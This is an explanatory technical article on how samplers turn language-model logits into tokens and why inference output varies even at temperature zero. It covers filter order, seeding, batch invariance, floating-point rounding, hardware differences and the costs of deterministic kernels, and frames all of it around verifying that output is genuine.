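# Sampler Determinism and Integrity in Language-Model Inference

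## What happens between a model's scores and the next word?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a score for every possible next piece of text. A separate, much smaller program called the sampler uses those scores to choose one piece. Research on language models mostly concerns the network, but a bug or a deliberate edit in the sampler also changes the output, and someone reading the finished text can rarely tell. A customer, a regulator, or one of the provider's own engineers who wants to check that a text came from a stated model under stated settings therefore has to know what the sampler does at each step.

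### Tokens, logits and the decoding loop

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, such as short words, fragments of longer ones, and punctuation marks. A model's vocabulary is the complete list of tokens it can handle, usually tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand in current models. One pass of computation through the network, called a forward pass, produces a number called a logit for each token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and have no fixed sum, and only the differences between them matter.

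The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, then

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values sum to 1. For example, if a vocabulary has only four tokens, A, B, C and D, with logits 2.0, 1.9, 0.5 and −1.0, their probabilities are about 0.459, 0.415, 0.102 and 0.023.

Text is generated in a loop called decoding. The network computes the logits, the sampler picks a token, the program appends that token to the text, and the network computes new logits for the longer text. The loop ends when the sampler picks a special end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit. Because each chosen token becomes part of the input to every later step, one different token early on can change the rest of the answer.

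### How the sampler reshapes the probabilities

The sampler usually adjusts the logits before it picks the next word. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source inference engines (programs that run models for many users at once), offer much the same adjustments. The definitions here mostly follow *sampling params*, SGLang's reference page for request settings.

Temperature, T, divides every logit before the softmax:

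pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and one below 1 sharpens it. At T = 2, the four tokens have probabilities of about 0.378, 0.359, 0.178 and 0.084, so D's chance rises from one in 44 to one in 12. As T approaches zero, the probability of the token with the largest logit approaches 1. A temperature of zero would require dividing by zero, so engines handle it as a special case. For any temperature below 0.00001, vLLM uses greedy decoding, which skips the random draw and returns the token with the largest logit.

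Other settings remove unlikely tokens by setting their logits to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a probability of zero. Top-k keeps the k tokens with the largest logits. Top-p sorts the tokens from most to least probable and keeps the smallest leading group whose total probability exceeds p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is larger than a set fraction m of the top token's probability. In terms of logits, min-p keeps token i if zᵢ > z_max + T · ln(m). With m = 0.2, the cutoff in the example is 0.39 at T = 1, which removes D, and −1.22 at T = 2, which keeps it. Temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, so it has no effect on which tokens top-k keeps, but it does affect which tokens top-p and min-p keep.

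Penalties discourage repetition. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of any token that has already appeared in the output, and a frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each appearance. A repetition penalty r usually divides positive logits by r and multiplies negative ones by r, since dividing a negative logit would make the token more likely. If A has already appeared and r is 1.2, its logit falls from 2.0 to 1.67 and B becomes the most likely token, so even greedy decoding selects it. Engines may also differ on what counts as an appearance. SGLang's developers describe the repetition penalty as acting on previously generated tokens, while vLLM's code also passes the prompt's tokens to its penalty function.

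A logit bias adds a number the user chooses to the scores of particular tokens. A grammar mask forces the output into a format such as JSON, a common notation for structured data. vLLM Academy's *Sampling & Decoding*, an unofficial course on vLLM, explains that a grammar engine tracks how much of the structure is complete, works out which tokens could legally come next, and has the sampler set the scores of all the others to minus infinity. If the grammar rules out A in the example, B's probability rises to 0.768.

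These settings can affect a request that does not mention them. By default, SGLang fills in several missing values, including temperature and top-p, from a configuration file that comes with the model. An operator can choose different defaults when starting the server. Two servers can therefore treat an identical request differently even when both are working correctly.

### The order of the steps

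The result depends on the order in which the sampler applies its settings, as well as on their values. Suppose a user asks for top-p 0.85 and temperature 2. If the sampler applies top-p first, A and B have a combined probability of 0.875, which meets the threshold, so the sampler drops C and D. If it applies temperature first, the combined probability of A and B falls to 0.737, so the sampler also keeps C, which brings the total to 0.916. After the sampler rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, C has a 19.5% chance of being chosen, instead of none.

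The vLLM code first converts the logits to 32-bit numbers, then applies any whitelist of allowed tokens, the exclusion of banned words, the logit bias, and the repetition, frequency and presence penalties. For a greedy request, it then selects the highest-scoring token and stops, because the remaining steps cannot change which token scores highest. For other requests, it applies temperature, then min-p, then a combined filter that applies top-k first and top-p to the tokens that remain.

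This order has changed within vLLM. Its older sampler, V0, also applied temperature first but ran min-p after top-k and top-p. The change is harmless at many settings, but at T = 1, top-p 0.88 and min-p 0.2, it affects which tokens remain. The old order keeps A, B and C because A and B together fall just short of 0.88. The new order runs min-p before top-p, which removes D and slightly raises the remaining probabilities. A and B then total 0.895, so top-p removes C.

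Other samplers differ more. According to *Sampling parameters* in its documentation, the inference engine mistral.rs applies temperature, top-k, top-p or min-p, and then penalties, so a penalty cannot affect which tokens pass the filters. A small software kit documented in lloyal-ai's *Interface SamplingParams* applies temperature last. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) also put temperature last in their pseudocode for a method of checking outputs, although they built their tool to work with vLLM. The last column below shows what each order would do to the four tokens.

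| Sampler | Order of filters and temperature | Kept at top-p 0.85, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, current | temperature, min-p, top-k, top-p | A, B, C |
| vLLM, older V0 | temperature, top-k and top-p, min-p | A, B, C |
| mistral.rs | temperature, top-k, top-p or min-p | A, B, C |
| lloyal-ai | top-k, typical-p (a further filter), top-p, min-p, temperature | A, B |
| Karvonen and colleagues, pseudocode | top-k, top-p, temperature | A, B |

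SGLang's reference page defines each setting and states that the sampler divides logits by a temperature of at least 0.000001, but it doesn't give the full order in which the sampler applies the settings. Hugging Face's Transformers, a library many researchers use to run models directly, passes the logits through a list of processors in order. In its version 4 releases, temperature came before top-k and top-p in that list; the library has since moved to version 5. Anyone recomputing an output from either engine should take the order from the source code of the exact release that produced it.

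An engine may also compute the probabilities it reports with its text at a different processing step from those it uses for sampling. By default, current vLLM computes the reported probabilities from the original logits, before applying penalties and temperature, whereas V0 computed them afterwards. At temperature 2, a user could see a reported probability of 0.023 for D when the sampler gave it 0.084.

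### Drawing a token from a seed

After the adjustments, the sampler draws a token from the resulting probabilities. Computers do this with a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic algorithm that expands a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that combines the seed with the token's position in the text, so that every position has its own repeatable random number. The same seed, position and probabilities then always produce the same token.

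Inverse-transform sampling uses one random number per token. It lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws a number u uniformly from that range, and selects the first token at which the running total exceeds u. In the example, A covers the stretch from 0 to 0.459, B runs to 0.875, C to 0.977, and D covers the rest. A draw of 0.46 falls just past A's boundary and selects B. Raising A's logit by 0.004 would move the boundary past 0.46 and select A. Lowering D's logit from −1.0 to −1.1 would also select A, because the probability D loses is spread across the other tokens, which shifts every boundary on the line.

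Gumbel-max sampling uses one random number for every token in the vocabulary. The sampler turns each uniform number uᵢ into gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ), which follows a bell-like but lopsided curve, the Gumbel distribution. It then takes the token with the largest value of

zᵢ / T + gᵢ

Each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. Suppose the four uniform numbers are 0.30, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.60. The noise values are then −0.19, 0.37, 1.50 and 0.67, and the sums at T = 1 are 1.81, 2.27, 2.00 and −0.33, so B is chosen. With this method, changing another token's logit affects the choice only if that token's sum rises above B's. C's logit would have to rise by more than 0.27 to change the choice, and lowering D's would have no effect. How easily a small disturbance changes the chosen token therefore depends on the drawing method as well as the size of the disturbance, which matters when a checker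 recomputes a draw from the same seed.

A sampler can add the noise to log probabilities instead of logits, since the two differ only by a constant, but it cannot add the noise to the probabilities themselves. Rinberg and colleagues describe this correctly in their text, but their pseudocode omits the logarithm, and a sampler that followed it exactly would pick D about 20% of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues report that most modern engines use Gumbel-max sampling because it runs more efficiently on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most models. vLLM uses an equivalent method. It divides each probability by a random number from the exponential distribution and picks the token with the largest result, and taking logarithms of those ratios gives the Gumbel formula. Modular, a company with its own inference engine, also provides a Gumbel-max function. Rinberg and colleagues list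 Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers, and Hugging Face as using inverse-transform sampling. However, Hugging Face's Transformers library calls a function in PyTorch, a general machine-learning library, to make the draw, so the method depends on the installed version of PyTorch. FlashInfer, a library of GPU routines that other engines build on, uses inverse-transform sampling in its batch-invariant mode.

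A seed therefore determines a draw only together with the sampling method, and that method sometimes changes while the server is running. When no request in a group has its own seed and at least one sets top-k or top-p, vLLM can use FlashInfer for the draw. FlashInfer's faster routine proposes tokens and rejects those that fail the filter, so it doesn't need to sort the vocabulary. vLLM's developers note in the code that the two routines are only statistically equivalent. Each token has the same chance under both, but a particular draw may differ. If any request has its own seed, vLLM uses the ordinary routine for the whole group. SGLang has a similar rule.

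The random numbers may depend on more than the seed. In FlashInfer's default mode, the random-number generator (Philox) also uses the request's slot in the batch, so the same seed in a different slot produces different numbers. Its batch-invariant mode uses only the seed and an offset that the caller supplies. SGLang lets users set a seed for each request at temperatures above zero, a feature announced in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). SGLang's developers warn that the seed gives the same tokens only when the logits are also the same.

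### The server around the sampler

Whether the logits are the same depends on the system that computes them. An inference server is software that keeps a model loaded on one or more GPUs, accepts requests from many users and schedules the work. To use the hardware efficiently, it computes the next tokens of many requests together, which is called batching. The size and membership of a batch depend on who else is using the service at that moment, which users can neither see nor control.

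Each request goes through two phases. In prefill, the network processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In decode, it produces the output one token at a time. During both phases, the server stores intermediate results for every token so far in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each step. Decode is slower per token because it spends much of its time reading this cache from memory. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of prefill at three to five times that of decode, and Rinberg and colleagues at three to ten times. This difference helps anyone checking a finished text, because all its tokens are already known and a single prefill pass gives the logits for every position. Servers can also keep the cached results for a common opening and reuse them for later requests. According to SGLang's developers, a prompt's logits can differ slightly depending on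 whether its opening was already cached.

Mixture-of-experts models can add another dependence on the rest of the batch. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step sends each token to only a few of them. Karvonen and colleagues point out that when experts have limited capacity, the other texts in the batch can affect which experts process a user's token.

Speculative decoding speeds up text generation. A smaller, faster draft model proposes several tokens, and the full model checks them in one forward pass, keeping those that pass an acceptance test. A correct test leaves the output probabilities unchanged, but it uses random numbers in a different pattern from ordinary sampling. SGLang, for example, ignores a request's seed under speculative decoding unless the operator has turned on its deterministic mode.

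### Four properties that are easy to confuse

People often use "deterministic" for several different things, and a system can have one of them and lack the others.

Run-to-run determinism means that the same computation on the same inputs, including the entire batch, gives bitwise identical results each time. Batch invariance means that one request's result does not depend on which or how many other requests the server computes with it. A server can easily be deterministic without being batch-invariant. If it receives the same batch of eight requests twice, all eight answers match to the last bit, but if it receives one of those requests alone, that request's logits may differ slightly. SGLang's *deterministic inference*, a guide to running the engine repeatably, attributes the difference to GPU routines that add numbers in a different order at different batch sizes, which changes the rounding.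 Such a server looks random to users, although each computation on it is repeatable.

Text is reproducible if another person can generate it again from the record of the request, possibly later and on different equipment. This depends on both the record and the machine. Batch invariance does not guarantee it, because if a batch-invariant server samples at temperature 1 with an unrecorded seed, nobody can regenerate the text. Even if the seed is recorded, a different model of GPU may round differently.

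Decoding integrity means that the emitted tokens are those the declared model, settings and seed would produce, up to benign numerical noise, which is the small differences in logits between honest runs. A provider might advertise a model at full precision but serve a quantized copy, with its weights stored in fewer bits to save memory. If its server is deterministic and batch-invariant, the customer gets the same answer from the wrong model every time, so repeating the request would not reveal the substitution. More commonly, an honest provider runs the declared model and settings, but two runs of the same request still diverge after a few hundred tokens because of rounding.

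Greedy decoding needs no random draw or seed, so in theory a given prompt should always produce the same text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that in practice it often does not, both on commercial services and when people run vLLM or SGLang on their own hardware.

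## Why does the same prompt give different text at temperature zero?

Language models do most of their arithmetic with numbers that hold only a few significant digits, so the GPU has to round as it calculates. This rounding makes the total of a long sum depend slightly on the order in which the GPU adds the terms. That order can change from one request to the next, which slightly changes the logits. The change usually doesn't affect the output, but when the top two tokens are almost tied, it can swap them, and the model then continues from a different text.

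### From a rounding error to a different answer

Many models run in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format that stores seven binary digits after the leading 1, which gives between two and three decimal digits of precision. The next BF16 number above 1.0 is 1.0078125. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the BF16 sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 therefore depends on the order of addition. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043, which is more than half the distance from 1.0 to the next BF16 number, so the total rounds up to 1.0078125. If 0.0016 is added to 1.0 first, the result rounds back to 1.0, and the same happens when 0.0027 is added.

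Floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for numbers of widely varying size, is not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c). Using more digits reduces the error but does not make the arithmetic associative. In the 32-bit format FP32, which stores 23 binary digits, both orders give the same total for the three numbers above, but the totals for 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 still differ in the last digits. Thinking Machines Lab shuffled a list of eight numbers 10,000 times and got 102 different totals, although the exact answer was zero. A forward pass contains a vast number of such sums, many with thousands of terms.

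A small error changes the chosen token only when the choice was close. In the four-token example, a greedy sampler picks A unless an error closes the 0.1 gap between A's logit and B's. A smaller error can change the result of seeded sampling. With inverse-transform sampling, the draw of 0.46 selected B because it fell just past A's boundary at 0.459. If rounding raises A's logit by 0.01, the boundary moves to 0.462 and the same draw selects A, even though the seed and settings are unchanged.

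Yuan and colleagues report a case in which a model answered the same question twice under greedy decoding. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, so the two answers diverged at that word.

After such a swap, the texts usually keep differing. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then repeated them on a server handling six requests a second, with every answer fixed at 512 tokens. The two versions typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed throughout. Once one token differed, though, most pairs differed again almost immediately. A token-by-token comparison can exaggerate the difference in content, since one extra word shifts everything after it. In another experiment, in *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026), about two thirds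 of the texts that diverged went on to share a run of eight tokens with the original.

### Random timing or changing load?

Rounding explains why the order of additions matters, but not why the order would change when the same prompt goes to the same machine. One common explanation is random timing. A GPU has many cores that work at once, and a kernel (a small program that the GPU runs, for example to multiply two matrices) can have each core add its share to a common total as soon as it finishes, using an operation called an atomic add. The order of additions then depends on the order in which the cores finish, which varies from run to run. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads, and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, quotes their passage as an example of this common explanation.

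Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab disputed that view in September 2025. They first multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and compared each result with a reference. All matched exactly, even though the GPU was using many cores and rounding throughout. They explained that a forward pass normally contains no atomic adds. When a batch has enough rows, each core can add up a whole row by itself. When cores must share a sum, common kernels combine the partial totals in a fixed order.

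They argue that the order of additions changes because the batch size changes. If a kernel has to add up 4,096 products for each of several hundred requests, it can keep every core busy by giving each one whole sums. With only one request, this would leave most cores idle, so a fast kernel splits the sum across cores and adds the partial totals at the end. Engineers call this split-K in matrix multiplication and split-KV in attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. Keeping each sum whole and splitting it are both correct and repeatable, but they group the additions differently. Kernels may also switch to a different hardware instruction for small batches, which can change the order again.

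Horace He and his colleagues showed that batch size can change a result by multiplying one row of a matrix by a second matrix, first alone and then as part of a 2,048-row batch. The results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The example exaggerates the problem because its inputs ran from −1,000 to 1,000, and products as large as a million cancelled one another. But running the script again gives the same discrepancy, so random timing cannot be the cause.

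They then asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". That split produced only two groups, so the other differences came from later near ties. When they repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

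The repeat is the strongest evidence for their diagnosis. The GPU's cores still ran in parallel, so if random timing had caused the variation, some of it should have remained. The test covers one prompt, one model and one software setup, but later work mostly agrees. Gond and colleagues also report that kernels in the forward pass do not use atomic additions. They found that NVIDIA's standard matrix multiplication gives a row the same result wherever it sits in the batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. Other users' requests therefore affect the result only through their number and length, not their content. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) calls atomics uncommon in this setting and treats changes in batch size and shape as a central source of variation.

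Not all kernels are deterministic from run to run, however. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the classic form of split-K uses atomic additions, so the output of a server that relies on it could vary even with identical batches. They also describe a problem with autotuning, in which software times several versions of a kernel on the local machine and keeps the fastest. When they repeated the search on the same GPU, it chose a different version for one of nine matrix shapes, because the leading candidates were almost equally fast. A server that tunes itself at startup could therefore give different logits after a restart. An auditor who relies on run-to-run determinism needs to know which kernels the server used.

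### Precision, GPU type and the number of GPUs

A checker who reruns a request on a different machine introduces further differences. Yuan and colleagues tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of which write long chains of reasoning before they answer. They ran each model with vLLM on mathematics and programming problems, using all 12 combinations of GPU type (NVIDIA L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). They repeated the experiment in BF16, FP32 and FP16, another 16-bit format, which stores ten binary digits of the fraction instead of BF16's seven.

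Precision made a large difference. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, one of the reasoning models gave answers that diverged between at least two of the 12 configurations on over 90% of problems in BF16 but on only 2.2% in FP32, where the divergence also tended to come much later in the text. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME'24), the same model's BF16 answers varied in length across configurations, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, and its accuracy also varied. FP16 usually fell between the other two formats, although the other reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24 varied more in FP16 than in BF16.

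For one model, the researchers also examined each configuration setting separately, measuring how much the top token's probability varied before the texts diverged. This probability tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, more with small batches than with large ones, and slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S. The researchers explain these patterns only tentatively.

The number of GPUs matters when a model runs with tensor parallelism, which splits the model's matrices across several GPUs because one would be too small or too slow. Each GPU computes part of a sum, and a step called all-reduce combines the partial results. Going from two GPUs to four splits the sum differently. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that changing only the number of GPUs can change the greedy output of existing serving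 frameworks, and that batch-invariant kernels do not solve the problem. The way GPUs combine their results also matters. Gond and colleagues list the common ring method, in which GPUs pass partial sums around a circle, as sensitive to both batch size and a request's position in the batch. A tree method avoids both problems under certain settings.

Cooper and colleagues isolated the effect of GPU type by running three small models on an A100, an L40S and an H100 with the same software. They used one GPU at a time, greedy decoding and a batch size of 32. For each model and test, the table gives two percentages for ordinary BF16, separated by a slash. The first is the share of problems on which at least two of the three GPU types gave different text. The second is the share of paired runs on the same GPU type that differed. The researchers attribute those differences purely to changes in how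 the server grouped requests.

| Model | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH500 | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 88.9 / 19.1 | 93.0 / 25.4 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 12.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.6 / 17.3 | 79.6 / 13.6 | 86.7 / 17.8 | 30.8 / 12.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.8 / 6.0 | 83.6 / 18.3 | 100 / 0 | 99.5 / 20.1 |

The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the cross-GPU figure covers three pairs of GPU types and a problem has three chances to count as different. That could make it up to three times as large as the figure for a single pair, even if changing the GPU had no effect of its own. In 11 of the 12 cells, however, it is more than three times as large. The exception is Llama-3.2-3B on GPQA-Diamond, where changes in grouping could account for all of the difference.

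Cooper and colleagues give two reasons why different types of GPU produce different results. NVIDIA's mathematics library uses different kernels on different chips, and these add numbers in different orders. The chips' tensor cores, circuits specialised for matrix multiplication, also round intermediate results in ways that NVIDIA has not officially documented and that change between generations. Running a model in FP32 does not necessarily avoid the tensor cores, because modern NVIDIA GPUs often carry out "FP32" multiplications in TF32, a format that rounds the inputs to ten binary digits. PyTorch's switch for turning TF32 off does not affect kernels written in Triton, a widely used language for GPU programs. A record stating only that a server used FP32 therefore leaves some doubt about which arithmetic it used.

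### Estimating how often a token will flip

Cooper and colleagues also explain why such small errors change so many answers. For each token, they measured the margin, which is the gap between the two highest logits, and the shift, which is how much that gap changed from one GPU to another. A token can change only if the shift is larger than the margin. In BF16, the median shift was 0.063. Across 2.6 million tokens, the margin was usually much larger, with model medians between 4 and 19, but about 1% of tokens had a margin below 0.1, and about one in 10,000 had one below 0.001.

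Only a shift towards the second-placed token can cause a flip, so the researchers halve the chance that the shift exceeds the margin:

p = ½ · P(margin < size of shift)

The chance that an answer of L tokens differs somewhere is then

1 − (1 − p)^L

For small margins, the share of tokens below a given margin rises roughly in proportion to it. With 1% of tokens below 0.1, about 0.63% fall below 0.063, so p is about 0.3%. A 300-token answer then has roughly a 61% chance of differing, and a 1,000-token answer about a 96% chance. This calculation uses the median shift for every token, whereas the researchers used the full range of shifts. Their predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured rate, so the method gives a rough estimate that tends to be too high. It also treats margins and shifts as unrelated, which may not be true.

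Making the error ten times smaller makes flips only about ten times rarer, because the chance of a near tie between the top two tokens shrinks in proportion to the gap between their scores. Extra precision therefore never rules flips out. Kernels that always add numbers in the same order can remove the error entirely in the operations they cover, but they run somewhat slower.

Some of the variation in the same study had nothing to do with arithmetic. The standard prompt template for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date, so the model's input changed when an experiment ran past midnight. Before the researchers held the date constant, this produced apparent differences between GPUs of up to 37.6% in cases that otherwise showed none. To rule out this kind of error, a checker needs the exact tokens the model received as well as the user's message.

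### Cached text and expert routing

The server's earlier activity can also affect the output, because some attention kernels process tokens already in the key-value cache separately from new ones. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a kernel processes tokens in blocks of 32. If 80 of a prompt's 128 tokens are cached, the kernel needs five blocks, three for the cached tokens and two for the 48 new ones. If none are cached, it needs four. The kernel therefore sums the same 128 contributions in different groups depending on how many tokens are cached.

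*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes an experiment that sent greedy requests one at a time, with a fixed seed and a batch size of one, and changed only whether the server could reuse a cached prefix (the opening part of a prompt). Reuse alone changed some of the output. Restoring the cache to the same state before each request removed the variation in the configurations tested, so the output there depended only on the request and the state of the cache. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that turning on prefix caching in vLLM changed the text for 30 to 52% of prompts across three model families, but those figures come from the guide's own internal tests, and the claim does not appear in vLLM's documentation.

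Even the ordinary cache for a single answer can alter the text. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) compared FP16 text generated with the cache to FP16 text generated by recomputing everything at each step. The two methods diverged under greedy decoding, and also under top-k and top-p sampling when both used the same seed at every step. The cache can also carry earlier errors forward. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared FP16 and BF16 output from a small model, TinyLlama-1.1B, and found 59 prompts on which the two formats diverged. On 25 of them, both formats chose the same token when only the step where the texts split was recomputed, so the disagreement had built up in the cache over earlier steps. A checker who recomputes a finished text in one prefill pass builds a fresh cache, so honest output may still show a few mismatches of this kind.

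Output depends more directly on other requests in mixture-of-experts models whose experts have limited capacity. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) defines the limit as the average number of tokens per expert multiplied by a capacity factor. Suppose a batch has eight tokens, each needs one of four experts, and the factor is 1. Each expert can then take two tokens. If three tokens are assigned to the same expert, a simple rule is to exclude whichever of them comes last in the batch. The basic routing procedure in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) also processes tokens in batch order.

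Losing an expert removes part of the computation, so it can change the logits far more than rounding does. It also makes the output depend on the content of other people's requests, because their text determines which experts fill up. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes the same dependence in a design where each expert picks a fixed number of tokens from the batch. Batch-invariant arithmetic cannot remove this effect. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, and batch-invariant kernels made all 1,000 of its Feynman answers identical, which suggests that no capacity limit was affecting that test. Even without a limit, rounding can change which expert is chosen when two have close scores. *IsoMoE* (2026) deals with machines that divide the experts between a CPU and a GPU. The two can round differently, so moving an expert from one to the other may change the output.

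### Variation inside the sampler

The sampler can also introduce differences. At temperature zero, the simplest cause is an exact tie. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two strong candidates with logits in that range can easily round to the same value. Converting the logits to 32 bits afterwards, as vLLM does, doesn't separate them. The sampler must then break the tie, and two programs with different rules for doing so will produce different text from identical logits. Cooper and colleagues traced one difference in Qwen3-4B's output to a tie, after they had fixed the order of additions in most of the network. At one token out of 381,426, the H100 computed an exact tie, while the other two GPUs gave one candidate a lead of 0.0000038. The H100's sampler chose the token with the lower number in the vocabulary, which was the other candidate. The final answer to the problem was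 the same on all three GPUs.

Random numbers are a source of variation only above temperature zero. If several requests draw from one shared stream, the numbers each request gets depend on the order of the draws. Suppose the next two numbers are 0.46 and 0.20. In the four-token example, a request that draws first gets 0.46 and selects B, but if another request draws before it, it gets 0.20 and selects A. Yuan and colleagues note that a change in the order of computation can alter the random sequence even with a fixed seed. Giving each request its own seed and position counter avoids the problem.

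The way a sampler sorts tokens can also change its output. Top-k and top-p keep the highest-ranked tokens, so a sampler that ranks them approximately to save time may keep a slightly different set. Even an exact sort can put tied tokens in either order. With inverse-transform sampling, swapping two tied tokens swaps their intervals in the cumulative distribution, so the same random draw can select the other token. None of this affects greedy decoding, which needs only the largest logit.

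Speculative decoding, however, can change greedy output through rounding. The full model accepts a draft token only if it matches the model's own first choice, so in theory the text should be identical to ordinary greedy decoding. But the model checks several tokens in one pass instead of computing them one by one, and the different shape of the computation leads to different rounding. *Text Speeding Itself Up* tested nine speculative setups on 300 prompts, with 100-token answers. Of the 2,700 answers, 94.0% matched ordinary greedy decoding exactly. The other 161 diverged at only 47 distinct points, and at 25 of those the two leading logits were exactly tied in FP16. The largest gap between the two at any of the 47 points was 0.023, compared with a median of 3.0 over all the generated tokens.

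*FACT* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Given the same preceding text in BF16, ordinary and speculative decoding chose different tokens at 128 of 12,800 positions. About 92% of those were exact ties, and in the rest the top two logits were at most two of BF16's smallest representable steps apart. In FP32, the methods agreed at all 52,224 positions tested. When each BF16 method continued from its own earlier tokens, agreement fell from 99% to 79.9%, because one early difference changed the text for every later comparison. Two honest systems can therefore look much less alike when their finished answers are compared than when their choices are compared one step at a time.

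Bugs can also cause differences that get blamed on rounding. When a server applies speculative decoding to a batch, it may accept four tokens for one request and one for another, so it must keep their positions and caches aligned. *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding* (2025) tested existing implementations and found two that failed to reproduce ordinary greedy output because of errors in this alignment. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), which surveys earlier work, reports an exact match rate of 95% for batches of eight once the errors are fixed, with the remaining differences attributed to floating-point arithmetic.

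The margin at the first differing token helps distinguish rounding from other causes. If the competing tokens were tied or nearly tied, ordinary rounding could explain the split, though *FACT* cautions that this doesn't prove the rest of the code is correct. If the leading token was ahead by 3, rounding of the size seen in these experiments could not have changed the choice, and the checker should look for a bug, a different setting or a different model.

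## Can inference be made exactly reproducible, and at what cost?

If every honest run of a request produced identical bits, any mismatch would mean that something had changed, and nobody would have to judge whether the difference was small enough to be rounding error. Engineers can already achieve this on fixed hardware and software. In published tests, doing so made inference anywhere from a few percent to several times slower.

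### Grades of determinism

A promise of determinism means little until it states what may vary without changing the result. NVIDIA (2026) spells this out in *Controlling Floating-Point Determinism in NVIDIA CCCL*, which describes a setting in one of its code libraries for adding up a list of numbers. The programmer chooses one of three levels:

- **Not guaranteed:** cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. This is usually the fastest option, especially for short lists.
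- **Run to run:** the GPU combines the numbers in a fixed tree. The total is the same each time for the same input, the same GPU and the same launch configuration, meaning the way the program divides its threads. This is the default.
- **GPU to GPU:** different GPUs also give the same bits. The method groups the numbers by exponent, so that the order of additions stops mattering. A summary on NVIDIA's page, labelled as AI-generated, puts the cost at 20 to 30% more time for large inputs.

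The setting covers only one of the many operations in a forward pass. Run-to-run determinism is also not enough for users of a shared server, who need the result to stay the same whatever the batch size and however the tokens are split between cached and new. Someone checking the text on other hardware may also need the result to stay the same when the number or type of GPUs changes.

### Fixing the order of additions

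Thinking Machines Lab identified three operations on a single GPU whose sums can change with the batch: RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention.

RMSNorm rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, which keeps their typical size steady from layer to layer. For a list of n numbers xᵢ with learned weights wᵢ, it computes

yᵢ = wᵢ · xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + xₙ²) / n)

Only the sum of squares depends on the order of additions. A standard kernel splits that sum across cores when the batch is small. The batch-invariant version always keeps a token's whole list on one core, even if other cores are idle. Thinking Machines Lab considers this tolerable because small batches finish quickly. Gond and colleagues found the lab's kernel to be up to 50% slower than the standard one, and a simpler version in SGLang to be up to seven times slower.

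For matrix multiplication, a kernel cuts the output into tiles and gives each tile to a core. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers makes 64 tiles of 128 by 128, which would leave 50 of the 114 cores idle on the H100 cards that Gond and colleagues used. A standard library may therefore split the sums across cores, or switch to smaller tiles and a different hardware instruction. The batch-invariant version uses one tile size and one instruction for every batch and never splits a sum. At small batch sizes, much of each tile is empty, and the GPU wastes computation on the empty part.

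Thinking Machines Lab's kernels ran about 20% slower than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library. Gond and colleagues tested the kernels on matrix sizes from Llama-3.1-8B and found a larger gap. The kernels peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for cuBLAS. They blame the missing split and several hardware features that the kernels don't use.

Attention is harder because each new token requires a sum over all the earlier ones, so the sum gets longer as the text grows. During decode, each request has only one new token, so a kernel often has to divide the earlier tokens among several cores to keep the GPU busy. It normally calculates how many groups it needs and makes them equal in size. With 1,000 earlier tokens, it might use four groups of 250, or two groups of 500 on a busier server.

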